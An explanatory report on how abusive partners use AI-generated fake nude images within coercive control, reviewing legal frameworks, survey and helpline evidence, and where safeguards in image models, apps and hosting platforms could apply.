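# Synthetic Sexual Images in Coercive Control: How Abusive Partners Use Them and Which Safeguards Fit

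## What coercive control is and where synthetic images enter it

Coercive control is a continuing pattern of intimidation, isolation and regulation by which one partner takes away the other's freedom. In an invented example, a husband reads his wife's messages every evening, keeps her bank card and quarrels with her friends until they stop calling. When she talks of leaving, he uses an app to turn a holiday photograph of her into a fake nude, shows it to her and says he will send it to her manager if she goes. The threat is one act among many, and it frightens her partly because of the others. He knows where she works, she has no money of her own, and she has few people left to tell. The following sections test safeguards in image models, apps and hosting platforms against conduct like his.

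### Stark's theory: a crime against liberty

Feminist researchers described this kind of domination well before it became a legal term. *Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer, 2020) traces it through work from 1979 onwards. The version adopted in law came from Evan Stark, an American sociologist who helped found an early shelter for battered women. In *Coercive Control* (2007), Stark drew on thirty years as an advocate, counsellor and forensic social worker. He concluded that most abused women seek help more because of a pattern of oppression than because of the violence. In his model, intimidation, isolation and control accompany physical abuse and matter just as much.

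Intimidation keeps victims afraid, isolation cuts them off from people who might help, and control governs the details of their daily lives. *Coercive Control* (The Advocates for Human Rights, 2012), a summary of one of Stark's articles, lists rules about money, food and transport, and about how a woman dresses, cleans, cooks and behaves in bed.

Stark defined coercion and control separately, and Stark and Hester (2019) repeat his definitions in *Coercive Control*, a review of the research since his book. Coercion is "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response". Control means "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". A threat can force the victim to do something now, while taking away money, transport and friends removes the means of refusing later. Where both occur, the victim lives in what Stark calls a "condition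 of unfreedom" and feels trapped. In the opening example, the threat to send the fake nude is coercion and the missing bank card is control, and each makes the other more effective.

Stark therefore calls the whole pattern a "liberty crime", closer to hostage-taking than to assault. This is also why he judges the pattern rather than the single incident. In *Evan Stark*, an interview for the documentary project Power and Control, he said that well over 90 percent of domestic violence incidents cause no injury. The typical incident is a push, a shove or pulled hair, which on its own will not alarm a police officer or a judge. Under a law that judges each incident separately, the abuse looks like a series of minor offences. Stark and Hester cite research on policing in Northumberland, in the north of England, where more than 96 percent of police calls about domestic abuse ended without conviction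 or punishment. Because officers treated every complaint as new, a man was no more likely to be punished for his fiftieth offence than for his first. Police could easily treat a fake nude that only the victim has seen as another minor incident.

Coercive control appears to do harm even when there is little violence. The best evidence that Stark and Hester report comes from 965 separating couples whom Arizona courts had ordered into mediation. Among the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had described moderate to high coercive control during the marriage but little or no physical violence. In a Finnish national sample, older women who had gone an average of ten years without being assaulted reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners still hit them. Couples in court mediation do not represent all couples,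 and Stark is reviewing his own theory (he and Hester acknowledge a stake in the policies). Still, the Arizona result is hard to reconcile with the view that injuries are the main sign of danger.

Much partner violence is not part of a general pattern of domination. Johnson (2008), in *Typology of Domestic Violence*, separated "intimate terrorism", which is violence used to control a partner, from the violence of victims who resist it and from "situational couple violence". *What Does the Research Tell Us?*, the UNC School of Government's notes on the book, describes situational violence as one or both partners turning violent over something specific, with neither trying to run the other's life. For example, a couple might fight about money and one of them throws a plate. By analogy, a man might make a fake nude of his partner in a rage after one quarrel, then regret it and delete it. He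 has still abused her, but his abuse differs from that of a husband who keeps the file and mentions it whenever his wife wants to go out.

Unlike Johnson, Stark and Hester argue that coercive control is not a type of violence, since perhaps a third of cases involve no notable violence. They also cite legal scholars who warn that when a couple separates and the record shows few assaults, officials tend to assume the case is one of the milder kind. The Arizona figures suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong.

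### The theory made law: section 76

England and Wales made coercive control an offence, drawing partly on Stark's book. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, in force since 29 December 2015, makes it a crime to engage "repeatedly or continuously" in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a person with whom the offender is "personally connected". The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, meaning that she fears on at least two occasions that the offender will use violence, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially harms her usual day-to-day activities. The offender must also know, or ought to know, that the behaviour will have a serious effect. The maximum sentence is five years. A defendant may argue that he believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and that his behaviour was reasonable, but not where he made the victim fear violence.

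In the husband's case, the alarm-or-distress route is more likely to apply, because a threat to publish a picture is not a threat of violence. Under the Home Office's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), a single occasion is not enough, but different kinds of abuse can add up to a pattern, so the fake nude would count alongside the bank card and the messages. The possible effects on a victim include changes in how she socialises and in her work. One entry in the guidance's list of behaviours within the range of the offence covers both threats to expose private sexual photos and false allegations to family, friends or colleagues "via photos or the internet". The latter fairly describes sending a manager a fake nude as though it were real.

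The English offence of coercive control at first excluded former partners who lived apart. An amendment removed that limit for conduct from 5 April 2023 onward, because control often continues or increases after a relationship ends. Scotland's Domestic Abuse Act of 2018 covered ex-partners from the start. Scottish courts also consider what the offender could reasonably understand about the harm, whereas the English offence requires proof of the effect on the victim.

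### Objections and replies

Stark wrote about men who entrap women, and he tied the tactic to inequality between the sexes. Hines and Douglas (2019), in *An Empirical Test of Johnson's Typology of Intimate Partner Violence*, object to the related claim that men commit most intimate terrorism, arguing that it rests on samples with data only on women, and only as victims. Sugiura, Button and colleagues (2024), in *The Technification of Domestic Abuse*, cite other researchers who find controlling behaviour by both sexes in heterosexual couples. Section 76 does not mention gender.

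Surveys that questioned both men and women found that women experienced this control more often. Stark and Hester describe a reanalysis of a large American survey in which 22% of women and 5.4% of men had experienced controlling violence from a former spouse. Using the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the researcher Andy Myhill counted people as controlled if a partner had both belittled them until they felt worthless and frightened them with threats of harm. Among those who reported any partner abuse, 30% of the women and 6% of the men met that test. The test misses control without threats of harm and depends on people admitting fear, so the true gap may be somewhat different, but it is unlikely to disappear. A British survey of 746 LGBT people found coercive control across all the groups it covered, though Stark says there is too little research to describe how it works in same-sex couples.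 Safeguards will probably be needed mostly against men who target women, but they should work just as well in other cases.

Coercive control is also hard to define precisely. Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon (2019), in *The Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, cite a review that counted 22 definitions, and they ask when a normal relationship becomes a criminal one. Every couple limits each other's choices to some extent. An abuser may also use a look or a phrase to warn the victim that she is close to breaking a rule, and that signal may mean nothing to an outsider.

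One answer is that the 22 definitions share a core: the abuser acts on purpose, the victim experiences the behaviour as unwelcome, and the abuser backs it with a credible threat. Crossman and Hardesty offer another, based on interviews with 22 divorced women that Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon discuss. All the women had lived with some control. Some described constraint through commitment, meaning compromises they made for the marriage or the children. Others described constraint through force, where the husband used the same social expectations to control them. The behaviours could be identical, and physical violence occurred in both groups. The sample is small and the women were looking back. The distinction is also useful mainly to someone who can hear the whole story, and an app that receives a photograph lacks that context. But a threat made with a fake nude is one of the easier cases, because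 nobody mistakes it for a compromise.

Sylvia Walby and Jude Towers, who work on measuring violence, worry that if control is a crime, attention to patterns will hide physical assaults that police already know how to prove. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, advises prosecutors to charge individual incidents as well as the pattern, especially where an incident carries a maximum sentence of five years or more. Stark reviewed 18 early prosecutions and found that prosecutors were using repeated physical and sexual abuse to prove the serious effect that the offence requires. He saw no change in how the police handled other partner abuse. His findings don't support Walby and Towers's worry, but 18 cases are too few to rule it out.

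The concern that criminalising coercive control could harm the women themselves is harder to answer. Many want the behaviour to stop but do not want their partner prosecuted. Abusers can also use the courts to control their partners, which the legal scholar Heather Douglas calls "legal systems abuse". Police sometimes arrest both partners, and The Advocates for Human Rights reports that victims have been arrested and charged under laws against "psychological violence". Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon (2021) add in *Why Criminalise Coercive Control?* that for ethnic minority women, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women and women with disabilities, going to the police may bring more state control over them and their children.

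Supporters reply that an offence covering the whole pattern of abuse puts each assault in context, alerts police to lesser acts that may escalate, and lets a court sentence for everything the offender did. Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon acknowledge these arguments but find no proof yet that the law has made women safer, and they don't accept growing use of the offence as proof. That seems right on the evidence they had. Their finding is a reason to care about safeguards that work before any complaint, because some victims will never make one.

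### What technology adds

Technology-facilitated abuse is abuse carried out through phones, accounts, apps or other digital tools. Very little of it needs skill. As Sugiura and colleagues explain, a partner often has the victim's phone within reach and already knows the passcode, or can guess it or force it out of her. They also use the term "digital coercive control", which Bridget Harris and Delanie Woodlock coined for such conduct. The term takes account of the abuser's intent, the effect on the victim and the context, as well as the device. Context matters because a controlling partner may check the victim's movements with the same location-sharing app that other people use to meet for lunch.

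Digital tools mainly extend an abuser's reach. A case study in the Home Office's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* describes a woman it calls Tania, whose husband sets up her phone with his own email address. He installs a tracking app and cameras, questions her about what he sees while he is away, and sends abusive messages to her family in her name. He can supervise her when she leaves the house, and this kind of control can continue after a woman moves out. In a 2017 study that Stark and Hester quote, over 90% of the women who had left an abusive man experienced abuse afterwards. An ex-partner who can no longer enter her home can still send messages, and if she blocks him, he can open false accounts or recruit friends to post for him. Online abuse usually accompanies other abuse. In a survey by the charity Refuge, 94% of women who had suffered abuse on social media had also suffered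 other domestic abuse.

Fake images extend this reach further. To threaten a woman with a sexual picture, a partner once needed a real one that she had sent him or that he had taken or stolen. Now he can make a fake from an ordinary photograph, and a former husband is likely to have hundreds. He can threaten her even if she never posed for an intimate picture, and changing her passwords does not remove the photographs he already has.

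### The images, the tools and the three layers

Image-based sexual abuse means making, taking or sharing sexual images of someone without consent, or threatening to do so. A synthetic intimate image is a sexual or nude image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. A nudify app is an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Sextortion is threatening to share sexual images to get something, such as money, sex, more images or a return to the relationship. The husband in the example commits sextortion even though he never asks for money, because he uses the threat to make her stay.

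Safeguards can be placed at three layers. The model layer includes the image model, with its training and refusals, and the repositories that share its weights, the numbers that make it run. The app layer includes the product a person uses to make images and the stores, advertisers, payment firms and web hosts that keep it running. The hosting layer includes the platforms, messaging services and websites that store or carry the finished image. The husband needed a model and an app to make his picture, but he showed it to her on his own phone, so platforms have nothing to detect or remove unless he sends it.

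## How often partners do this, and how good the evidence is

Platforms can't count a fake nude that a husband shows his wife only on his own phone. Researchers have to learn about such images from the people involved, through public surveys or the records of services where victims seek help. This evidence is enough to establish that partners make synthetic intimate images and threaten people with them, but too limited to establish how often they do so as part of coercive control.

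### What people admit to

The most useful recent survey is by Rebecca Umbach of Google, Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne, and three colleagues, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. A market research company recruited 7,231 adults from its online panels, about 2,400 each in Australia, the UK and the US. The researchers chose these countries for their heavy traffic in "deepfake porn" (a deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a real person, usually made with AI). They asked people directly whether, since turning 18, they had made, shared or threatened to share a fake or digitally altered sexual image of another adult without permission. According to Hedrih's (2026) summary for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 3.2% admitted doing at least one of these things with an AI image.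 Another 1.4% had used images altered without AI, and 0.5% did not know whether AI was involved.

The perpetrators most often targeted current or former sexual partners. Those who made images mostly said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and those who shared them mostly said it was for fun or as a joke. But 22% of the makers and 26% of the sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of the makers and 20% of the sharers did it for money.

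The national rates were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Their simple average is 4.1%, but weighting them by adult population (roughly 54 million, 21 million and 265 million) gives 3.2%. Umbach and Henry pooled countries this way in an earlier survey, so they very probably did the same here. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the US rate, and 6.1%, give or take a percentage point, is a better starting point for planning a service in Britain.

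The weighting also limits how far the details can be trusted. Taking 3.2% of 7,231 gives about 231 people, but the national rates imply that about 290 admitted something: roughly 147 in the UK, 84 in Australia and 63 in the US. If the breakdowns by motive and target use the same weights, each American's answer counts about five times as much as a British one, and the pooled percentages are only about as precise as those from a simple sample of 140 people. The 26% of sharers who wanted to ruin someone's reputation could then be anywhere from 19% to 33%, and the range is wider still because not everyone in the group had shared an image. It is therefore safe to say that a substantial minority meant to do damage, but not that sharers meant it more often than makers did.

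The finding about partners has better support from other research. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of over 16,000 adults in ten countries. It covered sexual images, real or fake, that were taken, made or shared without consent, and threats to share them. Most victims named a current or former partner as the perpetrator, and earlier studies had similar findings.

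A further 0.3% of the 2026 respondents had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. That is about 22 people, far too few to break down by country, sex or motive, since each person would account for four or five percentage points. The group still matters because these people needed no app or image model, so no filter could have stopped them. Their victims had no way of knowing that the images did not exist, and the existence of cheap tools presumably made the threat easier to believe.

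These figures rely on what perpetrators told a polling company. Some will have kept quiet, and a controlling man may not think of what he did as a threat, or may prefer to call it a joke. Careless or facetious answers can also inflate the estimate, especially when the behaviour is rare. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" without meaning it, that would account for nearly a third of the 3.2%. Google's part in the research is another reason to want an independent repeat. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, which describes a wider research project on the subject, lists Google's Trust & Safety research team as a collaborator, and the company has a commercial interest in how governments regulate such material.

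### Older figures and why they differ

Two earlier figures still circulate, though both describe an earlier stage of the problem. The lower one comes from the 2023 survey in ten countries. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, found that 2.2% of 16,693 adults had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% had been perpetrators. To be counted, respondents who reported an altered image had to say that it was a video, and then that the video was a deepfake. This would have left out still pictures from nudify apps and videos whose origin the victim was unsure of.

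The 2.2% combines three overlapping groups: 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to. People often misquote this figure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it as the share of people who said someone had generated intimate images of them. As for perpetrators, 1.0% admitted making deepfakes, 1.0% threatening to share them, and 0.7% sharing them. Threats were about as common as sharing, and a platform that looks only for uploaded images will miss the threats.

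The higher figure, about 14%, is the share of people who said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share an altered sexual image of them. It comes from a survey of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, which Flynn, Powell and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Criminology* in 2022. The researchers counted any digital alteration, including a face pasted onto a naked body with ordinary editing software as well as deepfakes. They also left out people over 64, who report less abuse of this kind than young people do. The difference between 14% and 2.2% is therefore due much more to the questions and the sample than to any change between the two surveys.

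The same caution applies to any claim that perpetration nearly doubled, from 1.8% in 2023 to 3.2% in the 2026 paper. The researchers widened the question from deepfake videos to AI images in general. They also changed the countries surveyed, adding Britain, where the figure was 6.1%, and dropping Belgium, where it had been 0.3%. In the US the figure was 2.6% both times. In Australia it rose from 2.4% to 3.5%, which could be due to growth, the wider question or a different panel of respondents. Making such images has become easier since 2023, and Umbach and colleagues expected the rates to climb, but their surveys do not yet prove a rise.

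Victims' answers are also incomplete, because many people never learn that someone has made a fake of them. This matters less for coercive control, since a partner who wants to frighten someone with a fake has to tell her about it. A survey of victims can therefore in principle pick up every threat, including those from partners who have no fake. It will miss fakes that a partner has made but not yet mentioned.

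### The men in the pictures

Among the people in the 2026 survey who had shared AI sexual images, 56% said the images showed men and 41% said they showed women. This differs from most writing on the subject and from what investigators find on the web. Crest Advisory, a British research consultancy on crime and policing, cites a 2019 study of 14,678 deepfake videos in which 96% were sexual and showed women. A 2023 study found that women made up 99% of the people shown in deepfake pornography.

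Some of the difference may be chance. The sample is equivalent to at most 140 people, so the true share of images showing men could be between about 48% and 64%, and an even split is possible. But in the ten-country survey, too, more men (1.6%) than women (0.8%) said that someone had threatened them with a deepfake. Umbach and colleagues suggest that the web and the surveys capture different victims. Online videos mostly show actresses and singers, who seldom answer opinion polls, while images made for extortion may never appear online. Earlier research found that men were more often victims of sextortion. Joking among male friends might also explain the difference, since fun was the most common reason for sharing, but nobody seems to have tested this.

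The surveys undermine the claim that nearly everyone in such images is a woman, but they have much less bearing on the claim that men use the images to control women. Myhill found a wide gap between the sexes in the Crime Survey for England and Wales when he looked for fear and degradation rather than acts alone. Image-based abuse follows a similar pattern. In the ten countries, men and women reported it at the same overall rate, but women reported greater harm.

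Döring and Le (2026) explain the difference by sexual double standards. They argue that a fabricated sexual picture of a woman sets off shaming and ostracism that "have no equivalent for male targets". Their point about women is persuasive, and a controlling partner relies on that shaming when he threatens to write to her employer. But they go too far in saying that men face no equivalent. In one study that Umbach and colleagues review, men whose intimate pictures someone had spread were over five times as likely as other men to show general signs of mental illness. Döring and Le's evidence comes from 134 Reddit posts, in which the perpetrators were mainly men and the victims and bystanders mainly women, often people close to the perpetrator. One bystander had discovered that her boyfriend was making deepfake pornography of her friends and family. People choose whether to post on Reddit,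 though, and men who feel ashamed may be the least likely to do so.

### What helplines record

Support services see cases that surveys miss, those bad enough to make someone ask for help. In *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Violence*, Storey and Pina (2025) reviewed all 4,501 cases of online harm reported to The Cyber Helpline, a British charity, between March 2019 and March 2021. They identified 554 (12.3%) in which the perpetrator was a current or former partner, broadly defined. Of the victims whose sex was recorded, 76% were women, but nearly half the records did not include the victim's sex.

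"Partner" includes some very short acquaintances. In 41% of the 554 cases the relationship had lasted between one night and a few months, and 45% of all the couples had only met online. Extortion made up 79% of cases in the brief relationships and 11% in the long ones. It was mostly committed by strangers the victim had begun dating, who recorded a sexual video call and then demanded payment. In the long relationships, 69% of cases involved unwanted contact, such as cyberstalking and harassment. Abuse by a controlling husband or ex-husband belongs with the long relationships, so the helpline's sextortion figures mostly reflect something other than partner control.

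The study has no category for fake images among its fourteen types of abuse, but some cases may still have involved them. The records end in March 2021, when such images were harder to make. The helpline also assigned each case a single overarching type, so it would have recorded a fake nude in a stalking case as stalking. Coercive control combines several kinds of abuse, so a system with one label per case is badly suited to finding it.

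Only four of the 554 victims were recorded as living with the perpetrator, although this detail was missing in a quarter of cases. Victims usually started by writing to a chatbot, which is risky for a woman whose husband reads her messages. Those who seek help have at least some privacy, know that the service exists and see what is happening as something a service can deal with.

Rising numbers also don't prove that abuse is rising. Partner cases at The Cyber Helpline went from 88 in the year before the first lockdown to 464 in the year after, and Storey and Pina take this as a sign that abuse grew. They may be right, but the helpline was also becoming better known, through a television feature and through training for the agencies that refer people to it. Its other cases rose about as fast, so the share of partner cases barely moved, from 13.3% to 12%. The domestic abuse charity Refuge reported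 a 950% increase in visits to its website during lockdowns, which is even harder to interpret because one person may visit many times and some visitors, such as journalists, may not be victims.

The share of victims who go to the police varies widely with who is surveyed. In a survey that British police commissioned from Crest Advisory, 51% of those who said they had been victims of a sexual deepfake had told the police. Among people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for victims, the figure was 4%. The first figure represents only 52 of about a hundred people, and those in the second group may have turned to the helpline because they did not want to go to the police. Neither figure measures how often women report partners who threaten them. In the ten-country survey, 31% of victims of image abuse had told nobody, so no service has a record of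 them.

Service records are still the best source on how a tactic works, which other abuse comes with it and what victims need. Refuge found that nearly all the women it surveyed about abuse on social media had also suffered other domestic abuse. That finding is valuable because it shows that the two often occur together among these women, but it does not show that nearly everyone worried about a fake image is in a controlling relationship.

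### What the public thinks of it

The same police-commissioned survey dealt mainly with attitudes. Crest Advisory questioned 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) published results in *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). In one scenario, a person makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells the partner about it, then shares it with others after an argument. Of those questioned, 13% thought this should be both legal and morally acceptable, and 9% were neutral.

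More than one in five respondents, then, did not object to conduct close to what this report covers. Some may have assumed that the partner agreed to the image because the partner knew about it, although the researchers meant the scenario to be non-consensual. The scenario also describes a single quarrel, which resembles what Johnson called situational violence, and leaves out the wider pattern of coercive control. Respondents might have judged more harshly if the person had also held the partner's bank card. Still, such attitudes are part of the threat to the victim, because some of the friends and relatives who receive the picture will see nothing wrong in the sender's behaviour.

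Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, report that about a quarter of respondents accepted or felt neutral about making, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent. Men under 45, people who watch pornography and people with misogynistic views were more likely to accept it. Although 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, most thought that crimes such as phone theft do more harm. Only 14% knew the law. The researchers point out that victims who expect such attitudes may not go to the police.

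Other survey results are less bleak. In 2023 Umbach and colleagues asked whether people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes an altered video of them without permission, and in all ten countries the median answer was the strongest possible disagreement. Part of the contrast must come from the wording, since it is easier to sympathise with a victim's distress than to say what the law should forbid. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, asked 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US to judge short scenarios, and found that opinions varied with the relationship to the person shown and with how the image was used.

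Of the 79 people in the British survey who had made any deepfake, 34% (about 27 people, or 1.6% of the sample) had made a sexual one of someone they knew. The NPCC calls the survey nationally representative, but Crest Advisory, which matched the sample to the population by gender, age, ethnicity and region, says the survey's design means nobody should generalise from the results to the wider population. Crest's advice is the safer guide, both for the 13% figure and for the 27 people.

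### What a survey would have to ask

Experts disagree on whether the evidence links sexual deepfakes to domestic abuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that sexual deepfakes are used in intimate partner abuse and affect women disproportionately. Crest Advisory told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it had not yet received enough evidence to connect deepfakes with online domestic abuse. Both positions make sense because the evidence shows that this abuse happens but not how often. Perpetrators name partners as their most common targets, but every survey so far counts acts, which does not distinguish a man who makes a fake after one quarrel from a husband who uses it to control his wife's life. Interviews, such as those Asher Flynn has held with perpetrators and victims, can show the full history of a case but not how common such cases are.

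A survey that could tell these men apart would need to follow up every "yes" with questions about the relationship:

- Was the person who did it a partner or ex-partner, and did it happen while the couple were together, during the separation or afterwards?
- Did they show the victim the image, only describe it, or send it to others? Does she know whether it exists?
- What did they want: money, sex, her return, her silence, or a concession over the children?
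- Did the same person, in the same period, also read her messages, follow her movements, control her money, keep her from friends or hurt her, and how often?
- Was she afraid, and what did she stop doing as a result?

The questions about fear and daily life would come close to measuring the serious effect that section 76 requires in England and Wales. Researchers should ask perpetrators the same questions about other behaviour, because a man who calls his threat a joke may still admit that he checks his wife's phone. They would also have to reach victims privately. Online questionnaires sent to phones that husbands read will miss the women researchers most need to hear from, and could endanger them.

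Such a survey would need about 38,500 respondents if about 2% of adults have been victims and half of those name a partner. It would then find about 385 victims of partners, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points either way. That is more than twice as many respondents as the ten-country survey had, for one country alone. Adding a few questions to an existing national crime survey would cost much less than starting a new one, and it would collect the answers alongside those to the partner-abuse questions that Myhill used. Helplines could begin sooner by recording whether a fake image, or the threat of one, played any part in a case, whatever the case's main category.

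## Threats and sextortion: what a fake image is used to obtain

A helpline that records a threat also needs to find out what the abuser wanted. He may want money or sex, but a controlling husband may only want his wife to stay home every Friday night. Researchers know about such demands mostly from interviews with victims. Most of those victims were threatened with real photographs, so their accounts apply only partly to fakes.

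### What carries over from real photographs

In *Image-Based Sexual Abuse as a Means of Coercive Control*, Henry, Gavey and Johnson (2023) report interviews with 29 women and one gender-diverse person who had suffered image-based sexual abuse as part of coercive control. They argue that abusive partners use sexual images to intimidate, entrap and degrade.

Most of those images were probably real. *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes 75 interviews that a larger team, including all three researchers, held in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and the thirty very likely come from that group. The team counted altered images as abuse, so a few of the thirty may have faced fakes. But it held the British interviews in 2018, when a convincing fake took more skill to make than it does now. *Shattering Lives and Myths*, McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson's report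 on the 25 British victims, describes controlling partners who used photographs and films they had really taken or received. Its example of a fake is the case of Sarah, who learned from an emailed warning that someone had pasted her face into hardcore pornography and posted it under her real name.

Intimidation should work in almost the same way with fake images as with real ones. Alison, one of the British interviewees, was 18 when her boyfriend photographed her while she was drunk. Whenever they argued afterwards, he said he would put the pictures on a website, and she gave in to keep the peace. Liz's boyfriend used to joke that if they ever fell out he could show people her photographs. Neither man needed to put anything online to frighten his girlfriend. A fake would have worked just as well, provided the woman expected other people to believe it or enjoy it.

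Liz saw the joke as controlling only in hindsight. Revealing Reality, a British research company, interviewed people aged 16 to 30 about nude images and similarly found that victims and perpetrators did not always regard coercion of this kind as abuse. A support service will therefore learn more by asking "Has anyone said they would show people a picture of you?" than by asking about abuse.

Entrapment applies only partly to synthetic images, because producing real images can itself be a means of control. Frances's partner began by asking for a picture while he was away for work. Then he told her what to wear and do, and let her know he was "with the boys", so she never knew who was looking. Eventually he wanted to film them having sex, and she agreed because she feared he would hit her. Through these requests he controlled what she did with her body and her time. A man with an app can get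 sexual images without any of these steps, but he can also use a fake to start them, by threatening to send it to others unless she supplies real images.

Fake images may make the degradation worse because the person making them can choose any scene, including one that never happened. An ex-partner also knows better than most what would shame the victim.

### What people who make fakes want

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 25 adults in Australia by Zoom in June 2024. Ten were perpetrators and fifteen were victims, and a recruitment company had found all of them through its database. The researchers asked directly about four acts: making a sexual deepfake, sharing one, threatening to make one, and threatening to share one.

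| Act | Perpetrators who reported doing it (of 10) | Victims who reported suffering it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Making | 10 | 9 |
| Sharing | 10 | 8 |
| Threatening to make | 0 | 8 |
| Threatening to share | 1 | 7 |

Victims reported threats about as often as the acts themselves, but only one perpetrator admitted to a threat. Perpetrators' accounts of sextortion are as unreliable in interviews as in surveys, so victims' accounts deserve more weight.

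The researchers found four motives. Only victims mentioned money, in four cases, and only perpetrators mentioned curiosity, especially those over 35 who had grown up without such tools. Both groups mentioned their friends' approval. One man made sexual fakes of male friends for stag parties, and another enjoyed it when his friends asked how he had done it. The fourth motive, causing harm, appeared only where the target was a partner, an ex-partner or someone who had rejected the perpetrator.

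That last finding matters for safeguards because a warning or a refusal may deter someone who is merely curious, while someone with a grievance is more likely to try another tool. However, the finding rests on a handful of people, and the researchers note that few of their cases involved partners. It also depends on what people are prepared to call harm. Idris, another perpetrator, made sexual images of a friend whom the group teased for "acting a bit gay", and he described this as humour, though his friend may well have felt humiliated. A safer reading is that perpetrators *admit* wanting to hurt someone mainly when they feel that person has rejected or wronged them.

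The two ex-partners who spoke most openly about revenge shared fakes to punish someone and did not bargain with anyone. Eugene put sexual fakes of his former boyfriend on dating apps because the man had cheated on him and left. Jesse sent fakes of a former lover, also an employee, to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. He considered posting them on pornography sites to damage her career but did not. This differs from sextortion, because a threat to publish loses much of its force once the picture is out.

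Punishment can still be a form of control. Stella, whose ex-partner made fakes of her as she was leaving him, said he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family and that "It was about control." She saw the fakes as a continuation of his earlier abuse. A woman whose partner has published one picture also has good reason to believe him if he threatens to publish another. Another victim, Ashanti, said she felt "held hostage" by the pictures. Stark similarly compares coercive control to hostage-taking.

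### What generation changes

A nudify app lets an abusive partner skip obtaining a real nude photograph, a step that gives the victim some chance to refuse or find out. The perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed described making the images as easy, and one, Malik, called this "quite scary".

As a result, refusing to send intimate pictures no longer protects anyone from a threat. Katherine, one of the British interviewees, had refused to have any, and thought her partner "could never threaten me" with images that did not exist. She later learned that he had been secretly photographing her since the relationship began, in the shower, while dressing and during sex. Refusal was already incomplete protection in 2018, but her partner needed years of access to her home to get round it. A stranger, or a man a woman has dated once, can now do so with a picture from her social media. Refusal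 still has some value, since a woman who has never had intimate pictures taken can truthfully say that any such picture of her is a fake.

A victim can't simply say the images are fake if her abuser mixes real ones with them. Deon, who altered a woman's real sexual pictures with others in an online group, said they faked some and made others "look worse than they were". Taylor, a victim, learned from messages at work that someone had opened an account in her name. It contained both her own pictures and images of her face on another woman's naked body. Viewers who recognise a real photograph are likely to assume that the others are real too. To correct them, she would have to tell her manager which pictures are really of her, which few people would want to do.

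Image generation also makes a threat believable when the abuser does not yet have an image. A friend of Zara's, whose romantic interest she had not returned, threatened to make naked pictures of her and say she had sent them to him. He told her that "no one would know". Twenty years ago, a woman who had never posed for such a picture could have dismissed that threat, but now a man who has no image when he makes it may be able to carry it out within an hour of her refusal. The eight victims who reported a threat to make an image therefore deserve as much attention as those whose abuser already had one.

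Deleting a fake gives the victim little protection. A man who deletes the file while she watches can make another the next day from the same photograph. If she gives in to his demands, she gets only his promise not to use a tool he still has.

A fake sexual image can humiliate a woman even in front of people who know it is fake. Others may believe it, since McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson warned even before today's tools existed that untrained viewers struggle to tell fake images from real ones. In time, easy fakery might help victims, because a manager who knows how simple it is may ignore the picture, as some people surely will. But a woman cannot know in advance how the person who opens the message will react.

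### When a victim gives in

A simple model helps to show where safeguards can act. It is the author's own illustration, and no study has tested it. Suppose that a victim weighs three things:

- *q* is the chance, as she sees it, that he will carry out the threat if she refuses.
- *H* is the harm to her if he does.
- *c* is the cost to her of giving in.

She gives in when *q* × *H* is greater than *c*.

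Suppose a teacher has separated from her husband and has asked for the children to spend fewer weekends with him. He threatens to send a fake nude of her to the head of her school unless she drops the request. She thinks there is an even chance that he means it, so *q* is 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, she rates the harm if he sends the image at 80 and the harm of dropping the request at 25. The expected harm of refusing is 0.5 × 80 = 40, which is more than 25, so she drops the request. The table changes one term at a time.

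| What happens | Term changed | *q* × *H* | *c* | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | none | 40 | 25 | Gives in |
| Image tools refuse him, and she believes he has no other way to make a fake | *q* falls to 0.2 | 16 | 25 | Refuses |
| Platforms remove the picture fast, so fewer people see it | *H* falls to 45 | 22.5 | 25 | Refuses, narrowly |
| A lawyer explains how hard the concession will be to undo | *c* rises to 45 | 40 | 45 | Refuses |

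Safeguards in the image model and the app mainly affect *q*, as does the prospect of prosecution, if it frightens the abuser. Safeguards on hosting platforms mainly affect *H*, though a platform that blocks the upload also lowers *q*. Support for the victim can affect any of the three. For example, an employer who has told staff how to treat such pictures reduces *H* before anyone sends one.

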